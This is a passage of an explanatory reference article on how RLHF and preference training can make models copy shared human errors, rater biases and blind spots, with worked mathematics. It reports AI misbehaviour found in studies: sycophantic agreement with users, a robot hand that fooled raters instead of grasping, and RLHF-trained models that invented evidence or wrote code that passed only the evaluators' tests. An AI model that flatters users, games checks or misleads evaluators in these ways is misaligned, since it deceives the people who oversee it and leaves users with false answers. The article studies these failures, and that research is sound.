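# Feedback training that pushes models to copy human perceptual biases and blind spots

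## What feedback training is and what counts as a human error

Feedback training means training an AI model on human labels, or on human choices between outputs. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the original ChatGPT. One intuition behind RLHF, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is mostly true, but not when the raters, the people who label data or choose between outputs, share a mistake. If most of them prefer the wrong answer, training rewards a model more for that answer than for the right one.

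### Two errors that most people make

In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described a figure made of two lines of equal length. One line has fins at each end that fold back over it, like arrowheads. The other has fins that spread outwards, and it looks longer. Knowing that the lines are equal does not remove the effect. As the philosopher Jerry Fodor put it, a person who has seen the lines measured "still finds one looking longer than the other" (quoted in Amir and Firestone, 2025, *Is visual perception WEIRD?*).

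Raters come from many countries, so it matters whether everybody sees the illusion. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI has reported that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed the figure to members of more than a dozen societies and reported a large effect among American students and almost none among the San of southern Africa. If they were right, a mixed pool of raters might partly cancel the error.

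Amir and Firestone think culture almost certainly doesn't explain the Müller-Lyer illusion. Other animals experience it, as do people born blind who later gained sight. The older field data also conflict. W.H.R. Rivers found a weaker effect in Murray Islanders than in English adults, but the strongest effect of all in two forest peoples of India. The case against culture is good for the Müller-Lyer figure but less secure for illusions in general, since researchers who compared rural and urban Namibians with British and American city dwellers have reported large differences on other illusions, including the café wall.

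The other example concerns reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which of two statements was more probable: "Linda is a bank teller", or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". The second was the choice of 85%. It cannot be right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the conjunction can be at most as probable as either of its parts:

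P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman therefore had 119 other students rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, where that reading is less natural, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The error rate fell to 57% when they changed the plain statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is an active feminist. Other psychologists have objected that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech. In one experiment that asked how many of 100 such women fit each description, errors dropped to about 20%. So some of the 85% probably comes from the wording, but the rest looks like a real failure of reasoning.

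In a variant of the Linda problem that resembles a rater's task, Tversky and Kahneman asked 58 students which of two short arguments was more convincing. The valid argument was that some bank tellers are not feminists and Linda could be one of them. The invalid one relied on her resemblance to an active feminist, and 65% chose it even though the correct reasoning was in front of them.

Training in statistics helped when people rated the two statements directly. In that format, 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. When people had to rank the statements in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it, about the same share as among novices. Practising physicians did no better on medical versions of the problem, making the error 91% of the time on average.

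### How a human choice becomes a training signal

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The online edition of Lambert's RLHF Book compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about Florida's governor, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Pretraining text also contains its writers' mistakes, so a model can learn a human error before any rater sees its output.

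The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers give the model questions paired with good answers, often written by people, and train it to produce similar answers. For a model that classifies images, people label each picture. Errors pass directly to the model at this stage. If the labellers write that one Müller-Lyer line is longer, the model learns to give that answer.

In the next stage, the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. These recorded choices are called preference data. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. Lambert notes that the winning answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, since it only had to beat the alternative and both may have been wrong.

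Developers then train a reward model, usually a modified copy of the language model, to give each answer a single score that predicts the raters' choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the gap between them into the probability that a rater picks A. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

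Suppose that raters chose between the two Linda statements as the students did, with 85% picking the conjunction. The best-fitting reward model would then score the wrong answer about 1.7 points above the right one. It would still fit the ratings extremely well, because the formula accounts only for how often raters prefer one answer to the other, not for which answer is true.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model, meaning the model as it stood before this stage:

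maximise: average reward − (1/η) × distance from the base model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number η is the optimisation pressure, and a larger η means training pushes harder towards high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for this quantity, while Lambert uses β for the inverse of η, so a large β in Lambert's notation keeps the model close to where it began. A later section covers how this stage can enlarge an error already present in the reward.

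*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation can use the same Bradley-Terry formula and the same human choices, so it does not protect against mistakes in those choices.

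This sequence was the standard recipe in 2022. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), open recipes had added reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks by 2024, such training became the centrepiece of DeepSeek R1 in 2025, and several developers began to train specialist models and merge them into one in 2026. Human comparisons are now one ingredient among several. Their share is hard to estimate because, as Lambert points out, nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models. Using AI feedback instead does not remove human errors if the model that gives it has picked up the same errors from people.

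### Random noise and shared error

Raters get tired, misread things and click the wrong button. These mistakes don't consistently favor one kind of answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula allows for them by treating each choice as a noisy sign of an underlying score. Collecting more choices averages them out. If each of 101 raters independently picks the right answer 70% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right.

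A shared error is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, so averaging their ratings does not remove it. On the Linda question, where 15% of raters chose correctly, adding more raters makes a wrong majority more likely. Whether an error is shared depends on who the raters are and how they are asked. A majority vote would correct the mistake among the graduate students who erred 36% of the time, but not among the physicians.

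Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across raters, and list cognitive biases (systematic departures of judgement from logic, probability or consistent choice) and common misconceptions among the causes of flawed labels. They class these as "tractable" problems, which better practice within RLHF could address, and human inability to evaluate hard tasks as a "fundamental" problem, which would need a different method. They call the line between the two categories soft, and the examples here show why. More time and care might help a rater get the Linda problem right. Looking longer at the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't help, but a rater can measure them with a ruler in seconds. In practice, what matters is whether raters have a way to check their impressions and whether anything prompts them to use it.

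### Three different failures

A model that has copied a shared error gives the same wrong answer that most people would give. In the Linda problem, for example, it tells every user that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Raters caused or reinforced this error by marking down the correct answer.

A blind spot is a kind of fault in outputs that raters fail to notice, even though they hold no false belief about it. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from the judgements of people watching two-dimensional images. Instead, it learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as grasping it. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. When raters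 cannot see a fault, their choices do not train the model to avoid it, and if the fault also makes the output look better, as with the hand, their choices encourage it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse the belief its user has expressed, even when it is false. The user's error need not be a common one. Shapira and colleagues measure how often a model agrees with the user's stance when that stance is false, and they exclude mistakes the model would make without such a cue. By that measure, a model that gets the Linda problem wrong is not sycophantic if the user has expressed no opinion.

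In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model is copying a human error or flattering the user, because users tend to make the common errors themselves. Suppose a user says that, of two equal lines, the one with spreading fins is longer, and the model agrees. Asking the model which line is longer without suggesting an answer could help identify the cause. So could having a user insist that the line with arrowheads is longer, even though it looks shorter. A sycophantic model would agree with that user, while a model that had only copied the illusion would disagree.

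### When a model should disagree with people

Correct divergence is an answer that is right and differs from what most people would say. Judging whether an answer is right therefore requires a standard other than majority opinion. For the Müller-Lyer lines the standard is measurement, and for Linda it is logic. Tversky and Kahneman note that an object has a correct size, whereas people with different knowledge may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same event. No single probability that Linda is a bank teller is correct for everybody, but everybody should rate it at least as likely as her being both a bank teller and a feminist.

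What counts as an error also depends on the question. The correct answer to "Which line is longer?" is neither. But "Which line looks longer?" is about human perception, so the correct answer is the one with spreading fins, and a model that replied "they are equal" would be wrong. The same is true of the Linda problem. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85% ranked feminist first, feminist bank teller next and bank teller last. The researchers called this finding "neither surprising nor objectionable", since they had asked about resemblance. People make an error when they answer the question about probability as if it were about resemblance.

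A good model needs to be able to predict human errors as well as give correct answers. For example, a designer choosing a page layout needs to know which line will look longer to readers. Rafailov and colleagues argue more generally that a language model should be able to recognize a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers about it.

Matters of taste have no correct answer apart from what people prefer. If most people prefer a warm reply over a brisk one for someone panicking about a presentation, that preference is the best guide available. But raters seldom compare answers on truth alone. Two answers usually differ in accuracy, tone, length and layout, and the rater makes a single choice between them. A vote for the less accurate answer may reflect a false belief, or a reasonable dislike of an accurate answer that was rude or unreadable.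 Researchers can't tell which from preference data alone.

The rest of this reference covers whether feedback training penalises correct answers that differ from human judgement, and whether developers can prevent this. A model that gets the Linda problem wrong doesn't settle whether the penalty exists, because the model may have learned the error in pretraining. The evidence has to show that raters mark correct answers down, or that training on their judgements moves a model towards the human error. Prevention is easiest where a proof checker or a measurement can replace the rater's opinion, and much harder where human judgement is the only available signal.

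## What raters mark down and what they overlook

Correct answers to counterintuitive questions often include caveats, contradict the person who asked or sound unfamiliar, and raters may mark them down for those qualities even when they don't think the answers are false. Studies of preference data mostly measure this kind of penalty. There is less evidence about raters who mark down a correct answer because they think it is false.

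### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how much an overall quality score depends on accuracy. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, and hired crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) to judge them. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of fault, including factual errors, repetition and refusal to answer. The researchers then estimated how much each fault lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it far less, so an overall score reflects accuracy somewhat but can easily hide factual errors.

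The fault reports also had problems. As an attention check, the researchers included texts that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the researchers had told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole text, which influences how they judge each part.

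Their main experiment used hidden instructions to make the models write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers supplied 7,200 annotations (including quality checks) on 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of fault for comparison. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary outputs, while the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

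Overall quality scores also rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be perfect). This doesn't show that confidence caused the higher scores, since good answers may sound more confident. The researchers also acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased, so the direction of the effect on factual judgements seems more certain than its size. If the effect holds generally, it puts correct answers that need qualification at a disadvantage, because a common misconception can usually be stated without qualification.

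### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to beliefs the user had stated or implied. A statistical model using only these features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 71.3% of comparisons it had not seen. This was about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data, so the features captured much of what can be predicted about the choices.

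Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response crowdworkers chose. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone predicted their choices even better, which fits what Hosking and colleagues found. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win, but a truthful response can conflict with the user's beliefs. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

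Users often say things that are true, and a response should then agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. They used an automated grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

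They applied the grader to the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who compare models on an open website. Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries and is designed to capture diverse values. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

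| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the data that Sharma and colleagues used, raters prefer agreement much more strongly when the user is right about a fact than when the user makes an invalid moral claim. In Chatbot Arena the pattern reverses. As the consequences of a claim grew more serious, the gap in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Raters therefore don't seem to favour flattery in every setting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think much depends on who does the rating and what the task asks of them, and they suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter may just pick the response they personally like.

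If most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but a model trained on their choices may still learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

Neither analysis can distinguish a rater who rewards flattery from one who shares the user's mistake. If a user writes that going out in the cold with wet hair causes colds, a rater who believes it too and votes for the response that agrees is sincerely judging accuracy.

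### Familiar text and long text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters also favour answers that read like text they have met before, a tendency they call typicality bias. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have found that people tend to like what they have seen often and to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues express it as an extra term in the reward:

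r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the score that reflects raters' preferences, r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and ε is noise. The probability that a base model gives to the answer, π_ref(y | x), serves as a measure of familiarity because the model learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. Familiarity has no effect on the score when α is zero, but when α is positive, the more familiar of two equally useful answers gets a higher score.

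To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then measured each response's probability under two base models. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Taken at face value, an α of 0.57 means that an answer's score rises by 0.57 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of its probability. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-unit difference would turn an even choice into a split of about 64 to 36.

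This is decent evidence that raters prefer the more familiar answer when two answers seem equally correct. It is weaker evidence that they reject correct answers for being unfamiliar, because the test compared only answers with the same correctness rating. Those ratings also came from people, so if the raters shared a misconception, a right answer and a wrong one could have been rated the same and compared as if they were equally correct. A base model may also give a higher probability to clearer or better organised text, which raters would have good reason to prefer.

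The formula implies that an unfamiliar correct answer wins most votes over a familiar incorrect one only if its advantage in real usefulness is larger than α times its disadvantage in familiarity. If α is 0.57 and the answers differ by two units of log-probability, the correct answer would have to be more than 1.14 points higher in usefulness. Pairs matched on correctness can't show whether raters actually make that trade.

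*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that typicality bias persists as preference datasets grow, and that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. According to the same paper, a trained model's range of outputs can be too wide or too narrow, depending on the model and the data, although such findings are often taken to mean that it must be too narrow.

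Longer answers can also win votes without being better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model using a reward learned from upvotes on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and the model's answers became longer and worse.

A trained model's preference for long answers doesn't prove that raters share it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF and found a weak correlation of 0.16 between a response's length and its score. When Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random half of the comparisons, which removes any information about what raters preferred, the correlation rose to 0.39. Reward models seem to rely on length when the labels contain little information.

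### How stable the judgements are

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to record, but *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. It draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or gave different answers to the same question a few months apart.

They looked for similar behaviour in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. They searched for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 36% were. One person in PRISM gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. A PluriHarms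 rater gave the maximum harm score to one request for help with defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version of much the same request.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency did not average out over many raters, as random inconsistency would. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

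It is less clear whether the filtered verdicts are better. There is no independent measure of how harmful a prompt is, and somebody who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain some of the link between consistency and severity. The PluriHarms comparisons also rest on only seven pairs of prompts, rated by 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model. The study does show that the choice of raters can change a substantial share of majority labels, even when they all followed the same instructions.

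Wu tested stability another way, using a method psychologists call choice blindness. In the original version, experimenters asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained in detail why they had picked it. Wu had 50 participants compare pairs of AI responses and justify each choice on the next page. On a fifth of the trials, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice.

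Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The justification page instead showed a rival answer that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The finding suggests that many of these preferences were weak, and that a written justification is poor evidence of why a rater voted as they did. Participants also agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would be 50%. But nobody swaps choices in real annotation work, so the experiment doesn't show that the recorded votes are wrong. It also doesn't show that a different question format would have changed them. In addition, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness of the swap, and some may have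 noticed it but assumed that they had misclicked.

Using AI judges instead of people does not obviously help. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, apparently after checking their earlier text. But when Wu openly pressured the models to abandon their real choice, the 13 models with usable results gave way at a median rate of 91.4%.

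Developers may have trouble noticing unstable labels. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing labels on the closest comparisons did far more damage than reversing as many easy ones. An error that raters share would be even harder to catch, because developers normally check a reward model against more ratings of the same kind, which would contain the error too.

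Working conditions could also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress, for example from reviewing distressing material, changes what raters reward, and that colleagues under the same conditions might shift together. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data yet.

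Inconsistent ratings and shared errors are different problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. People who look at the Müller-Lyer lines say the same line looks longer every time, so they would pass any consistency test. A developer who kept only the most consistent raters would keep this mistake, and might even strengthen it by removing people who had answered at random.

### Faults that raters miss

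People who were paying attention still mistakenly thought the simulated robot hand was grasping its object, because the images lacked the depth information they needed. A second camera would probably have shown that it wasn't. With text, the relevant information is often available but takes too long to find.

Wen and colleagues measured how often people miss such faults before and after a model's RLHF training. The first task used long stories, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), each with a question and two possible answers. A model chose an answer and argued for it, and 35 evaluators experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

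RLHF raised evaluators' approval of the models' outputs by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but made the outputs barely more correct. Wen and colleagues then examined questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, the share of these wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

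The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence from the stories and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming result shows a blind spot more clearly. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and didn't try complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests, as a stand-in for human approval. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

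Many researchers have cited the study as a natural example of RLHF teaching a model to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that much of the effect may come from faults in the set-up. During training on the reading task, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified at least 86% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to earn a higher reward.

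Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena. With the original code, accuracy fell slightly during training while the reward rose, as Wen and colleagues had reported. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the failure to learn, but the original decline in accuracy seems to depend on other details as well.

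*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a response from Wen and colleagues. They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long document. The second point has some force, since raters do face such limits. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither feature, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid both.

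The critique is persuasive on the reading task, at least for the set-up that Chandna and colleagues reran. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment, where the problem was milder because the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The size of the effect in a well-built training process is therefore unknown.

The figures from before RLHF don't depend on the disputed training. Even then, evaluators with three minutes and the whole story accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers, and they would have accepted about half by guessing. They also accepted three in ten faulty programs. Raters who work at a similar pace on similarly long material would probably miss many errors that they could have found with more time.

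### Correct answers beside convincing wrong ones

The most direct way to test whether raters penalise correct but counterintuitive answers is to ask them to choose between one and an intuitive wrong answer. Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar test when they asked students to choose between two arguments about Linda, but the students were not rating a model's output, and the experiment covered only one problem.

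A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues is closer to a rater's work. They gathered 266 misconceptions, partly from existing collections and partly by using GPT-4, and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty. The easiest include the claims that climate change is a hoax and that sound can travel through a vacuum. Among the hardest is the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational, which sounds reasonable but is false because the square root of 2 multiplied by itself is 2.

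For each misconception, crowdworkers compared two responses, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed convincingly. Five people judged each pair, without internet access or any other way to check facts. They had not stated the misconception themselves, so they had no view to defend unless they happened to share it. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

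The researchers also scored the responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2, a model trained partly on human choices. It scored the false response higher than the explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It scored the false response higher than a correction with no explanation for 95% of all the misconceptions. True answers did much better with reasons, which suggests that the amount of explanation matters a great deal to these comparisons.

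The crowdworkers' choices are an imperfect measure of shared error. The researchers deliberately made the false responses persuasive, generating 4,096 candidates for each and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Raters would seldom see such persuasive falsehoods in ordinary work, although a more capable model might produce them. The difficulty levels came from Claude 2's estimates of how likely each claim was to be true, so they show what misled a model and only indirectly what misleads people. Because every user had stated the false belief, a vote for the wrong response could reflect the rater's own error, the quality of the argument or a preference for responses that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that some of its "misconceptions" may turn out to be true.

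The claim that raters mark down correct answers because they are counterintuitive rests mainly on indirect evidence. People make shared errors when they answer such questions themselves, and raters reward confidence, agreement and familiarity, all of which can be present in an answer that repeats a popular misconception. These tendencies probably lead raters to vote against correct answers at least sometimes, but the studies above don't establish how often. A later section covers a related test of how accurately annotators judge counterintuitive policy findings.

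A cleaner experiment would match the two answers for length, tone and amount of explanation, and leave the user's opinion out of the prompt. It would also include questions whose intuitive answer is correct. If raters chose the right answer much more often on those questions than on the counterintuitive ones, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much they penalize correct answers for being counterintuitive.

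## How training turns a shared rater error into model behaviour

If raters choose a wrong answer three times out of four, a model trained on their choices could give that answer far more or far less often than they do, depending on how common the answer was before training and how strongly training optimises for the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues worked out this relationship for sycophancy. Their first theorem holds for any behaviour that one can score in a response, so it also applies to a model that gives the intuitive wrong answer to the Linda problem, though they don't make that application themselves.

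### How training reweights a model's answers

Reinforcement learning in RLHF tries to raise the average reward without moving too far from the base model. Suppose it finds the best possible balance. Shifting a little probability from one answer to another then brings no benefit, so the reward minus the penalty must come out the same for every answer:

r(y) − (1/η) · log(π(y) / π_base(y)) = constant

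Here y is an answer to a particular question, r(y) is its score, and π_base(y) and π(y) are its probabilities before and after training. Rearranging gives the trained model:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(η · r(y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's score. An answer the base model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however much raters would like it.

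With only one wrong answer and one right answer, the formula becomes simpler. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between their scores is the logarithm of the raters' odds of preferring the wrong one. Therefore:

error odds after training = error odds before training × (raters' odds of preferring the error)^η

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent result for both RLHF and direct preference optimisation in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. When η is 1, the model's new odds are its old odds times the raters' odds, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

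### A worked example

Suppose a base model answers a question wrongly 30% of the time, and raters prefer the wrong answer to the right one 75% of the time. The odds that raters prefer the wrong answer are 3 to 1, so the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. The model's odds of answering wrongly start at 30 to 70 and triple each time η rises by one. The table shows the resulting error rates for this example and two variations.

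| Training | Base model errs 30%, raters prefer the error 75% | Base model errs 30%, raters prefer the truth 60% | Base model errs 1%, raters prefer the error 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| η = 1 | 56% | 22% | 3% |
| η = 2 | 79% | 16% | 8% |
| η = 3 | 92% | 11% | 21% |
| η = 10 | over 99.9% | 0.7% | 99.8% |

At η = 1 the model errs less often than the raters, because the base model usually gave the right answer and training has only partly overridden that tendency. At η = 2 the model errs more often than the raters.

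Random rater errors have the opposite effect. If raters choose correctly 60% of the time, stronger training lowers the model's error rate, even though 40% of the recorded choices are wrong. Slocum and colleagues point out that exaggerating the majority's view can therefore be useful, because it removes random mistakes much as a majority vote would. They cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, much of which researchers attribute to random noise.

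Reward models also cope well with random errors, but they cannot recover in the same way from errors that raters share. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, after replacing some of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on a standard test was 80% with a quarter of the labels corrupted and 72% with three quarters corrupted. It fell to 53%, close to chance, only when every label was random.

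Real training may use much higher values of η than 3. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose settings equivalent to an η between 10 and 100. If the base model is neutral between two answers and 80% of raters prefer one of them, an η of 10 makes the trained model give that answer 99.9999% of the time. These figures assume training runs to completion. Developers often stop earlier, which limits the effect, though Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early doesn't change the result training moves the model toward.

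Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With the 30% base model and raters who favour the error, best-of-8 returns a wrong answer whenever at least one of the eight is wrong:

1 − 0.7^8 ≈ 94%

The size of the raters' majority makes no difference here. If only 51% preferred the error, an accurate reward model would still rank it first, and best-of-8 would still select it 94% of the time. If 60% preferred the truth, best-of-8 would be wrong only when all eight answers were wrong, which happens in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts.

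### Average scores and persuasive answers

Real questions have many possible answers, and the reward model may score one wrong answer much higher than another. The theorem from Shapira and colleagues covers this more general case:

change in error rate = Cov(g, exp(η · r)) / average of exp(η · r)

Here g is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The covariance, Cov, measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. Both it and the average are taken over the answers the base model would give. Training therefore makes an error more common exactly when wrong answers have a larger average weight than right ones. In the worked example at η = 1, the wrong answer has a weight of 3 and the right answer a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.42 and the average weight is 1.6, so the error rate rises by 0.42/1.6, or about 26 percentage points, from 30% to 56%.

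At low optimization pressure, the error grows if wrong answers score higher on average than right ones, a difference that Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. As the pressure rises, the average matters less and the highest-scoring answers matter more, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score.

They give a counterexample in which this reverses the direction of the change. A similar case could mislead a developer. Suppose every right answer scores 1 and almost every wrong answer scores 0, but one wrong answer in 100 is so persuasive that it scores 5. Right answers still have the higher average score, and training at η = 0.5 cuts the error rate from 30% to 22%. With heavier training, at η = 2, the error rate is 93%, and nearly all the errors are the persuasive answers. A developer who checked only the average scores, or tested only a lightly trained model, would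 expect training to help.

The mean reward gap comes from the raters' choices. To measure their contribution, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic, which for wrong and right answers is:

B = average of log[P(wrong preferred to right) / P(right preferred to wrong)]

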